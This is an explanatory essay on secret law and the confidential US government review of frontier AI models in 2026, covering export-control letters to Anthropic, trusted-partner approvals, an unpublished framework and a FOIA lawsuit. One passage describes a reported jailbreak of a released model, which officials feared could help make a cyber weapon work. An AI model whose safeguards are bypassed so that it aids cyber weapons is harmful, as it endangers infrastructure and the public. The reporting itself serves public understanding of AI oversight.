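# Secret Law and Confidential AI Regulation

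## What secret law is and what confidential AI regulation decides

Secret law is binding law, or a binding interpretation of law, that a government keeps from the public. It includes unpublished rules and directives, as well as legal opinions that officials must follow. The best-known American examples come from national security and include Justice Department opinions on interrogation and targeted killing, and secret rulings of a surveillance court. The issue now arises for artificial intelligence too, because under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 the US government reviews the most capable AI models before release, using a classified threshold. In such a scheme, officials decide whether a rule covers a model, what the rule's words mean, who gets an exemption, and what a laboratory must do next, and they may share these decisions with only one developer at a time. Whether these decisions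 could build up into a body of law beyond the reach of courts and voters depends first on what counts as law and what counts as secret.

### Law, and when it is secret

Goitein (2016), in *The New Era of Secret Law*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, uses "secret law" to mean "any law withheld from the public". Most of the difficulty is in defining "law". Goitein includes any government pronouncement that officials treat as binding and that sets a standard for future conduct, so an agency's internal guidelines can qualify alongside statutes and court judgments. Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, uses nearly the same test: a text is law if it lays down general rules or principles that the relevant officials regard as binding on their own conduct. On this view, a memorandum or manual can be law whatever its title, but an order to carry out one particular action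 is not.

Dakota Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State University, defines secret law slightly differently in a Just Security essay, *It's Time to Come to Terms With Secret Law*, as "legal authorities that require compliance that are classified or otherwise unpublished". This definition doesn't require a law to be general, so it would include a sealed order telling one company to do one thing, which would fail Manes's test. The difference hardly matters for surveillance rules that affect millions of people, but it matters a good deal for AI, where few developers train the strongest models and a rule may apply to only one company. Goitein suggests a solution based on the federal statute on agency procedure, which defines a "rule" to include statements of "particular applicability and future effect". Specialists take this to mean that a rule may address a very small number of people. A requirement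 counts as a rule because it governs future conduct, even if only one company is in a position to break it.

"Unpublished" also covers more than "withheld". In the early nineteenth century Congress ordered 5,000 sets of the federal statutes for distribution, but it took fifty years to find a printer who completed the job. Those laws were hard to find, though nobody was hiding them. Rudesill's longer law review article, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), instead uses "withheld from the public", which better describes deliberate concealment.

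Law can be secret to different degrees. Manes counts a surveillance ruling as secret law even when the government shows it to security-cleared lawyers for the telephone companies, because a duty of silence stops them from passing it on. By that standard, a threshold that an AI developer learns in confidence is still secret. Rudesill, in Just Security, distinguishes shallow secrets, which the public knows exist, from deep secrets, whose existence officials conceal. A classified threshold under a published order is a shallow secret, while an unannounced exemption from that threshold would be a deep one.

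Some commentators reply that rules addressed only to officials need be known only to officials. Goitein answers that the government's duties and the people's rights are often two sides of the same thing. Her example is a rule permitting surveillance, which requires nothing of private citizens but still affects their privacy. The same reasoning applies to a voluntary AI review. A developer may be free to stay out, but if officials treat the review's threshold as binding on themselves, the threshold meets Manes's test.

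### Facts, implementation and rules

Manes uses search warrants to show that secrecy about law raises a problem of its own. Few people object when a judge issues a warrant under seal, which hides facts (the suspect, the address) and implementation (when officers will arrive) but leaves the rule that allows the search public. More people would object to a secret doctrine about when the police may search a house.

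Rudesill, in Just Security, separates "secret fact" from "secret law" and puts intelligence sources, plans and weapons systems on the fact side. Goitein distinguishes a law from its implementation. Together, these distinctions give three things a government may conceal: the facts of a case, the way officials carry out a rule, and the rule itself, including its meaning. Goitein concedes that citizens cannot object to a hidden violation any more than to a hidden rule, and bases the difference largely on how long each lasts and how many cases it affects. A badly planned operation may be over in days, while a bad interpretation governs every similar case until somebody withdraws it, which institutions seldom do. This is a difference of degree, since a secret programme can run for years and an agency can drop a guideline in a week. It supports a stronger presumption against hiding rules, but not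 a sharp line between rules and their implementation.

Secret interpretation is the easiest of these to overlook because the text being interpreted is public. For example, anyone could read a statute about "relevant" records without knowing that a court had secretly interpreted it to cover Americans' phone records in bulk.

### Who interprets in secret

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), part of the Justice Department, answers legal questions from the President and executive agencies under authority delegated by the Attorney General. OLC calls its answers "controlling advice" in *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions*, and Manes notes that executive officials regard a formal opinion as binding unless the Attorney General or the President overrules it. OLC does not advise Congress, courts or private parties, according to *Best Practices for OLC Opinions* (2005), so an AI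 company could not ask for an opinion, but an agency reviewing its models could. The executive branch largely decides who sees the answer. Goitein reports that the Justice Department once refused to show the National Security Agency's own general counsel the legal justification for that agency's warrantless surveillance. Congress has a right to see the executive branch's secret law in only a few situations.

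A 1978 statute created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court. The government applies to the court for permission to conduct surveillance, and a judge decides, usually after hearing only the government. The order binds the agencies and any company that must help them. A company may contest it, but Goitein knew of only one that had done so before Edward Snowden's disclosures of 2013. Since a 2015 reform, the court has been able to call on independent lawyers for another point of view, though it may decline to. The government and certain members of Congress see the classified rulings, and under the same reform the public gets significant opinions in redacted or summarised form. This history is relevant to AI review because the court began by ruling on individual applications, much as a regulator rules on individual models, and after the attacks of September 2001 moved on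 to long opinions setting the legal terms of whole programmes. Rudesill, in Just Security, describes the outcome as a body of classified common law.

The best-known counts of secret law are now ten years old. In 2016 Goitein found at least 74 OLC opinions, memoranda and letters from 2002 to 2009 that remained entirely classified, and 25 to 30 still-classified FISA court opinions or orders from mid-2003 to mid-2013 that the Attorney General had deemed significant. Goitein also found that the United States had made 807 secret agreements with other countries between 2004 and 2014, or 42 per cent of the total. *The Government's Addiction to Secret Law* (Goitein 2016), a newspaper article from the same year, uses the milder word "unpublished" for them. Rudesill counted 94 classified addenda to which Congress had given legal force over 36 years. Goitein's figures are incomplete because agencies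 did not keep systematic records of their own secrecy, and the government may have released some of the documents since.

### Grounds for withholding

Officials who want to keep an AI ruling confidential can cite several justifications, each of which protects a different interest. Classification protects national security. Officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage they expect from disclosure, and they can classify a rule as easily as a fact.

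Trade-secret protection serves the company. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone a right to agency records, subject to listed exemptions. One exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from a person or business. A laboratory's training method would be an obvious candidate for this exemption, but the government's own threshold would not, because no company supplied it.

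Legal privilege protects communications, and FOIA's Exemption 5 covers memoranda within and between agencies that a private opponent could not obtain in a lawsuit. The Department of Justice's guide to the exemption lists three main privileges, which cover deliberation before a decision, lawyers' preparation for litigation, and advice between lawyer and client. The deliberative privilege lapses once a record is 25 years old, according to the department's *Exemption 5* training slides. Letters to and from a regulated company fit the exemption badly. In *Klamath* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat exchanges between the Interior Department and several Indian tribes as internal, because the tribes were pressing their own interests and seeking a benefit at others' expense. A laboratory asking permission to release its product looks similar. But a lower court in 2012 was more generous to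 a contractor whose interests it did not consider adverse to the government's, so whether the exemption covers a laboratory's letters is open to argument.

### Working law

FOIA also addresses secret law directly. According to *A Resurgence of Secret Law* (Jaffer, 2016), one of the Act's original provisions requires agencies to disclose the law they actually apply. Lawyers call that law an agency's "working law," and the leading case is *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975).

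The National Labor Relations Board handles charges of unfair labour practices, and its General Counsel decides which go forward. In 1971 a regional director rejected a charge by the retailer Sears based on an internal memorandum from Washington. Sears asked for five years of such memoranda on related questions, arguing that on some issues they were the only source of the agency's law. The General Counsel refused, saying they were only guides for the regional directors.

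The Supreme Court, whose opinion FindLaw reproduces, held that the agency had to disclose memoranda explaining a decision *not* to file a complaint, because they disposed of the case. The agency could withhold memoranda directing a complaint, because the General Counsel was about to become a party to litigation and the law protects a litigant's preparation. The Court reasoned that advice given before a decision deserves protection because advisers may hold back if they expect publication, but publishing an explanation of a decision already made cannot harm the advice that led to it. It found in FOIA a "strong congressional aversion" to secret agency law, and that sentence established the phrase "secret law" in American case law. It also held that an agency that expressly adopts an internal memorandum in a final opinion can no longer withhold the memorandum under Exemption 5.

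Later courts have had trouble telling working law from advice. The Department of Justice guide describes two decisions from the same appeals court. In 1997 the court ordered the release of memoranda that tax authority lawyers had sent to field staff. It did so because the memoranda stated the agency's legal position, even though they did not bind the final decision-maker. In 2014 it let the government withhold an OLC opinion written for the FBI, reasoning that OLC has no authority to set the FBI's investigative policy. An opinion can therefore be "controlling" inside the executive branch and still count as advice when an outsider requests it. Guidance from an AI regulator's lawyers to its own reviewers would resemble the tax memoranda, while an OLC opinion addressed to that regulator might well stay secret.

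*Sears* defeats only claims of deliberative privilege. FOIA's other exemptions still apply, so classified working law can remain secret. Rudesill observes in Just Security that courts usually do not look behind the classification for legal rules. FOIA also does not require an agency to write an opinion when no other law does, so a regulator that grants exemptions in one unexplained line leaves very little to request.

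### An imaginary review

Suppose a rule requires developers to submit a model for government review before "release" if it scores 60 or more on a test of hacking skill. One laboratory's model scores 64.

The score is a fact. It may be commercially valuable or dangerous to publish, but it sets no standard for anybody.

The threshold of 60 is law, even though it too is just a number, because it applies to every future model and determines which developers have a duty. Officials could have good grounds to publish the figure but hide the reasons for choosing it, which may include facts about weaknesses in national defences, and the test questions, which belong to implementation. They might also want to hide the figure itself for fear that developers would aim for 59, but they would then be keeping a law secret, because the threshold would still be a law rather than a fact.

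Officials then decide that "release" includes giving the model to fifty business customers. This decision is law because it interprets a legal term, and it contains no laboratory's secrets. If it appears only in a letter to one developer, every other developer will keep reading "release" in its ordinary sense.

An exemption usually mixes fact and law. Suppose the regulator exempts the laboratory because its model will run only on government computers. The contract and the location of the computers are facts, but the principle that models confined to government computers fall outside the rule is law if officials would apply it to the next applicant. The closest parallel in *Sears* is the memorandum explaining why no complaint would be filed, which decided one party's case and had to be disclosed.

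Whether an instruction to one laboratory counts as law depends on its wording. "Do not ship this model until you have repaired the fault we found" applies a rule to a case, so it is a specific order under Manes's test, though Rudesill's broader wording could cover it. "Do not ship any model trained by this method without our consent" sets a standard for future conduct, which makes it law under Goitein's definition even if only one laboratory receives it.

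## How the United States has reviewed frontier AI models since June 2026

The American system for reviewing frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, began with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Over the following months, officials made one company restrict two models, approved the early customers for others, and completed a framework for reviewing models before release. They published almost none of the documents behind these decisions. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies, letters that reporters obtained, and a lawsuit.

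### The order of 2 June

The order's review provisions deal with one danger, the skill of AI models at cyber operations. Trump gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, or set of tests, for this skill and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials choose who learns of them. The order applies the word "classified" to the benchmarking process, but the threshold is classified too, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

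By the same deadline, 1 August, the departments had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered, and could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and officials would also select "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the government's access period ends when the model goes to these partners, although reporters usually describe it as running until public release, which comes later.

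Trump added a clause saying that this part of the order does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves the authority departments already hold by statute. The Commerce Department therefore kept its power to license exports, and used it ten days later. The order also creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials held a model for 40 days.

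The administration pulled an earlier version of the executive order at the last moment, when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's client alert (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). The Next Web reported that a mandatory 90-day review became a voluntary 30-day window during drafting.

The government had tested AI models confidentially before the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes earlier agreements that gave a federal standards institute access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, before and after release. Like the order, those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. The order added an official category of model, a secret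 threshold for entering it, and a role for the government in choosing who gets a model first. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in July that the order does not define the category.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public earlier in June, with safeguards that stopped it from answering certain requests about cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 was a version without some of those safeguards, intended for a limited group of institutions. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which repeats a Bloomberg report, Anthropic had to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if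 it did not comply.

The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), explains that it also affected American customers in practice, because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. The company switched both models off for everyone. It had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed when it later sued for the government's records.

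The public learned of the letter from its recipient, Anthropic, which described the restriction the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security noted at the time that the government itself had not publicised the order, the reason for it, or its legal basis.

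Lawyers therefore had to guess which law applied. On 15 June, Rozenshtein thought Commerce was most likely relying on its export regulations. Those regulations let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-control office, send an "is informed" letter telling one company that it now needs a licence for a stated kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually come before a new regulation. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

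Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review. It confirmed the guess and took the form of an "is informed" requirement. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS inform a person that specific exports need a licence. Both texts were already public, but applying them to a model that runs on Anthropic's own computers required a disputed interpretation of "export".

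The reasons stayed unclear for longer than the legal basis. Lutnick gave none in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws. The company said that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein reports a much more serious account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to repair the fault or withdraw the model.

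Even if one account is entirely correct, another developer can't learn from it how serious a jailbreak must be before the government will act. Anthropic argued that applying the Fable 5 standard across the industry would halt all new frontier models. Officials reportedly had no plans to do so, even for models with comparable cyber skill. A competitor could read the whole letter after 16 June but still not know whether its own model was at risk.

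Officials elsewhere in government may not have known much more beforehand. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the controls had not had an interagency review and that the law did not require one. Members of Congress were asking questions by 18 June, when the U.S. House of Representatives' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) described the action as an apparently significant new use of export powers.

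### Trusted partners before the framework

On 26 June, five weeks before the framework was due, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. He allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to "entities identified in Annex A" without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* says the permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees. According to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating, and reserved the right to change the licence requirements. He mentioned no change for Fable 5.

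The letter's wording soon became known because several news organisations saw it, but the names in its annex did not. In September Protect Democracy was still complaining that the government had disclosed neither the organisations nor the criteria for choosing them. Anthropic described the organisations only as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By comparison, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in June through the company's own invitation programme.

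OpenAI accepted a similar limit without any reported export letter. Also on 26 June, it publicly announced that, at the administration's request, it would release a preview of GPT-5.6 only to partners the US government had approved. It released the model more widely on 9 July, after more work with officials. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government, but makes the claim "on information and belief", meaning that it believes the claim but has no first-hand knowledge of it.

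Lutnick announced the end of the controls on Anthropic in a post on X on 30 June. He referred to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks" that the two models now presented, meaning the risk that the technology would reach people who should not have it. DW reported that, in a letter seen by Reuters, he said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including proactively detecting and addressing security risks.

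Anthropic published some of what it was offering. It would restore Fable 5 with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks but interrupted some routine coding. It would also give the government access to models and safeguards before release, share information about jailbreaks and misuse, and set aside resources for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Other developers could therefore see some of Anthropic's commitments but could not tell how much the government would require of them in the same position.

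### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework had been finished by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The official would not describe the framework's contents, identify who had seen them, or say when companies would start using it. Axios pointed out that Trump's order did not classify the framework. "Just because things are unclassified", the official replied, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

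The next day officials briefed company staff at the White House. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), and other reports add Google. Axios reported in September (*Scoop*, 2026) that officials did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so even these companies were largely relying on memory. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Companies that were not invited knew only what the press reported. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that some people in the industry worried these companies would not know enough about the review to volunteer for it.

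The fullest account of the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for its 4 August report, *Scoop* (Axios 2026). They said the framework covers models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but only if the models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the underlying files private. They said it excludes open models, whose developers publish these files so that others can run the models on their own machines, and explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released.

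During the 30-day review, a covered model would stay in a high-security environment, where fewer employees could use it and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from various parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version.

This definition differs from the one in the June order, in which Trump told the NSA director to set a threshold based on tests of cyber skill and did not distinguish between open and closed models. If Axios' sources are right, officials introduced that distinction in a document they then declined to publish. This matters because it exempts developers of open models from the review, whatever their models can do. Officials told companies at the meeting that they were considering extending the review to open models, according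 to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. If they did, a developer planning an open release would have no official text to check for the change.

The sources said neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" had a clear definition. Five weeks later, sources told Axios that companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would examine their models, or what made a model count as covered. One of them summed up the definition as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". These are second-hand descriptions of a document that people saw briefly, and a classified threshold may supply the precision the framework lacks. But a company that has not been given the threshold cannot use it to decide whether to submit a model voluntarily.

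In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators asked in August for an unclassified account of current policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. In September, more than two dozen organisations of the left and right called for the White House to publish its AI framework in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), though they accepted that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the text. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private.

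### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy had already sent Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests on 7 August to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms on which they took part, and the legal authority for the arrangement. It also asked for fast handling, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and each release may bring new decisions about access. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days.

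On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the federal district court in Washington (*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*). It also sought a preliminary injunction, supported by witness declarations, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy 2026). In its complaint, it said that it was not seeking classified information and that its requests did not cover the benchmarks and thresholds. It argued that the framework itself was unclassified, based on the order and what officials had told reporters.

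The White House science office released the first documents within two weeks. Almost all of the substance in the 132 pages was blacked out, as the AI commentator Gary Marcus showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus 2026). The pages revealed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US Chief Technology Officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

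On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record:

- the framework's text
- the documents identifying trusted partners
- the records of legal authority
- the terms given to AI companies for joining GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had announced in July

The government answered on 30 October with a letter and a *Vaughn* index, which describes each withheld record and gives the agency's grounds for withholding it, so that the requester and the judge can assess those grounds. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a site that covers AI lawsuits, describes both documents. The agencies found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all, saying they could not reasonably separate out any part for release. The Information's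 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal despite the September agreement.

One record is the framework itself, a seven-page Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July. The government withheld it under three FOIA exemptions. Exemption 1 covers national security, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 5 is the hardest to reconcile with the White House's description of the framework as complete, because its deliberative privilege is for advice given before a decision. But the government also invoked the privileges for presidential communications and lawyers' advice in its letter, and a valid claim under Exemption 1 would be enough by itself to justify withholding the document.

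Exemption 1 applies only to records that officials have properly classified. In October the government wrote that disclosing the framework could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", wording close to the standard for Top Secret. But on 3 August an official who was asked about it had talked about "unclassified" things, and that month other officials had shown the text to staff from many companies. Axios' accounts of that meeting mention a ban on photographs but no security clearances.

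Innocent explanations could reconcile the two positions. The official may have spoken imprecisely, only some passages may be classified, or someone may have classified the document after the meeting. Each explanation would have different consequences in court, and the index, as Bot Mutiny describes it, does not show which is correct.

Another record, also seven pages long, is a draft executive order on AI security dated 24 May, nine days before Trump signed the final order. The government withheld it under Exemption 5 alone. According to the index, the draft includes a discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) about authorities. The government cites this draft as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It lists no finished OLC opinion on the subject and no memorandum written after the framework took shape. Officials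 had not publicly identified a statute that authorises either programme by the time Protect Democracy sued. OLC's lawyers may have fully addressed the question of legal authority in the draft, but readers outside the government cannot tell, and such a discussion may fall well short of a formal opinion.

The remaining 28 records, totaling 46 pages, are emails to AI laboratories, except for one letter from the Commerce Department. Officials use these messages to identify the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government withheld them under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and the government explained that the partner lists derive from confidential customer lists that ONCD had received for national security purposes. It did not claim Exemption 5 for these messages.

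These messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. They sent an average of one message every three days. The Commerce letter may be the one that Lutnick sent to Anthropic on 26 June with its annex of names, though the index entry, as reported, does not confirm this. The government listed nothing that it described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the claimed exemptions by 6 November.

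### Rules, interpretations, rulings and exemptions

The table groups these decisions by type. "Exemption" here means relief from an AI rule, not a FOIA ground for withholding a record.

| Decision | Kind | What the public knows | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | Rule | Its purpose and who sets it | The threshold and the tests |
| Framework of 31 July | Rule | Its title and length, and second-hand accounts of its contents | The text |
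| Exclusion of open models | Exemption, or a limit on the rule | Second-hand accounts | The wording and the official reasons |
| Legal authority for the framework | Interpretation | The existence of a draft that discusses it | The discussion |
| Letter of 12 June | Ruling | The text, through Bloomberg | The standard that Anthropic failed to meet |
| Letter of 26 June | Exemption | Much of the wording, through reporters | The names in Annex A |
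| 28 messages about trusted partners | Rulings | Their number, dates and total length | The names and any reasons |

Some of these labels are debatable. Excluding open models is an exemption if the June order covers every model above the NSA's threshold; otherwise, it is part of the definition of the framework's scope. Either way, the exclusion is general and governs future cases, so it counts as law under both Goitein's and Manes's definitions, provided officials treat it as binding.

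The letter of 12 June is harder to classify because Lutnick addressed one company about two models. Under Manes's test, it would probably be a specific order. But Lutnick required a licence for every future transfer of those models "until further notice", which resembles the one-company rules that Goitein counts as law. The letter's text is public in any case because it was leaked.

The criteria for choosing trusted partners matter more than the partners' names. A list of customers is a fact about a company's business, and there may be good reasons to hide which organisations hold a powerful hacking tool. A principle such as "no partner may have a foreign parent company" would be a rule, and officials could publish it without naming anyone. No record in the index is described as a set of criteria, but one may still exist, since Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to documents that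 identify the partners, and the criteria may be in the seven-page framework. Officials may instead decide each list as it comes. In that case the 28 messages would be the only written evidence of how they choose, and a laboratory that received one would still not know how officials had treated its competitors.

OpenAI's limit on GPT-5.6 may not belong in the table, because the company says it was complying with a request from the administration. No licence was required, so there was no ruling to appeal and no exemption to seek. Customers outside the approved list still had to wait, as they would have under an order.

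## The view that law kept secret should not bind

A company that missed the White House briefing in August may find its model subject to a rule it has never read. One school of thought holds that the company would have no duty to obey such a rule. The best-known source of this view is *The Morality of Law* (1964), by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Later writers extended the argument from the people who must obey a rule to everyone else who lives under it. This matters for AI because officials have told some developers what they want but have told the public very little.

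### Fuller's inept king

Fuller tells the story of Rex, a king who repeatedly tries and fails to make law. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008), a blog post, lists Rex's eight mistakes. One is failing to publicise his rules, "or at least to make available to the affected party" the ones that party must observe. Rex also decides every case ad hoc, makes rules that are retroactive, unintelligible, contradictory or impossible to obey, changes them too often, and lets officials depart from what he announced.

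Fuller cared about these mistakes because each one undermines the duty to obey. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's lecture notes, *Philosophy of Law Spring 2022* (2022), he says that a country that fails totally on any of the eight counts has no legal system at all. This has little bearing on the United States, which publishes its statutes with few exceptions. He also says that nobody can have a moral obligation to obey a rule that the authorities hide from him. This second claim does apply to a single rule, but it excuses only people who don't know the rule. Anthropic could not have used this excuse, because it read the licence requirement of 12 June in a letter addressed to it, but a small developer that nobody had told could have.

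Goitein quotes other reasons Fuller gave for publishing laws, and these hold even when everyone bound by a rule knows it. Fuller accepted that few citizens read statutes, but thought publication worth the trouble if one in a hundred did. Publication exposes a law to public criticism and lets outsiders notice when officials themselves disregard it.

Manes points out that Fuller also allowed an exception, because he thought "grim necessity" might sometimes require a secret law. Fuller's example was research into a new military weapon, and *The Many Faces of Secrecy* suggests that he may have had the Manhattan Project in mind. Officials who regard frontier models as potential cyber weapons could cite this exception to justify keeping their test questions secret. The exception is harder to apply to a standing review of commercial products.

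Many philosophers reject Fuller's idea that a secret rule fails to be law. Legal positivists define law by social facts, such as which rules officials accept as binding, so for them a secret rule can be law, however objectionable. Manes uses a definition of this kind because defining law as public would settle in advance whether secret law can be legitimate. Donohue (2019), in *(Dys)Functional Secrecy*, replies that even a positivist may be unable to say that a legal system exists if it hides its law from the public. Even if that is true of a whole system, it is hard to see why one unpublished threshold could not be law. The case against secrecy doesn't depend on denying that secret rules are law, since someone can accept that a hidden rule is law and object to hiding it for that reason. Whether a court would enforce such a rule is a separate question of legal doctrine.

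### People whom the rule does not address

Christopher Kutz, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in "Secret Law and the Value of Publicity" that law is one of the ways a political community answers questions about itself, such as who its members are and what they stand for. His reason for publicity is therefore unrelated to obedience. He holds that secret law "severs me from membership in my state", in words that Goitein quotes, because a citizen who cannot know the law cannot tell whether her values agree or conflict with her state's.

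Kutz's main example is the secret legal opinions on torture after 2001. Almost no American was likely to interrogate a prisoner or become one, but he thinks every American had a stake in whether the law allowed torture, including those who never voted on it. The argument applies to some AI rules more than others. A cut-off score on a hacking test reflects little of a nation's values compared with a principle about which organisations may use a powerful model first, or whether foreign employees may have access to it.

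Goitein uses Kutz to strengthen her argument that secret law is worse than secret implementation, because a law expresses norms that a single operation does not. One objection is that officials could publish an admirable law and secretly ignore it. Goitein answers that officials rarely run a programme that violates published law without first obtaining a secret legal opinion that permits it, so the harm still comes from secret law. The torture opinions and the bulk collection of phone records fit this pattern, but those cases came to light, and nobody can count the programmes that officials ran without asking a lawyer.

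### The Feingold hearing

Senator Russ Feingold brought these arguments to Congress on 30 April 2008, when he chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on secret law. The government had just released a memorandum on interrogation that John Yoo had written in March 2003 for the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). Feingold (2008), in *Opening Statement of U.S. Senator Russ Feingold*, said that the executive branch had followed the memorandum as law for nine months and withheld it for years as classified. He accepted that officials may black out intelligence sources and methods, but he found none in the memorandum's 81 pages.

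*Secret Law and the Threat to Democratic and Accountable Government* (2008), the transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, shows that experts shared the politician's complaint. J. William Leonard, who had overseen classification policy across the executive branch until 2007, called the memorandum pure legal analysis and its classification one of the worst abuses he had seen. Heidi Kitrosser, a constitutional scholar, argued that the Constitution lets the executive carry out policies in secret only if the policies themselves are public. On her view, a lot depends on whether the AI framework merely carries out the June order or also makes policy. The reported exclusion of open models, which the order doesn't mention, looks like policy.

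Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, described the case of a citizen subject to a rule she could not read. In October 2004 Helen Chenoweth, a former member of Congress, was about to fly from Boise to Reno when airport staff told her she needed a pat-down. She asked to see the regulation. When they refused, she declined the search and did not board. Aftergood concluded that the law's requirements must be "clear and discoverable" (Federation of American Scientists, 2008).

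OLC had taken the position that a President can waive or modify a published executive order by not following it, without telling anyone. Feingold agreed that Presidents may change their orders, but objected that a silent change leaves the old text in place to mislead people. If OLC still holds its position, a President could abandon the 30-day limit in the AI order (Executive Order 14409) while developers and senators continued to read "30 days" in the published text.

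### The argument in steps

The critics' case can be set out as four premises:

1. People must be able to follow the law, and to know what it lets officials do to them.
2. People must be able to contest official decisions that break or misapply it.
3. People must be able to change it through their representatives.
4. They can do none of this without the law's text or, where officials have given the text an unexpected meaning, without that meaning.

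On the strict view, officials who hide a law's text or meaning therefore have no right to demand obedience to it. Goitein accepts the premises but does not draw this conclusion, since her proposed reforms would still allow some secret rules for a limited time.

All four premises are easy to accept for a rule that binds millions of people. They are harder to accept if the rule binds only five or six AI developers and officials have told each of them what it is.

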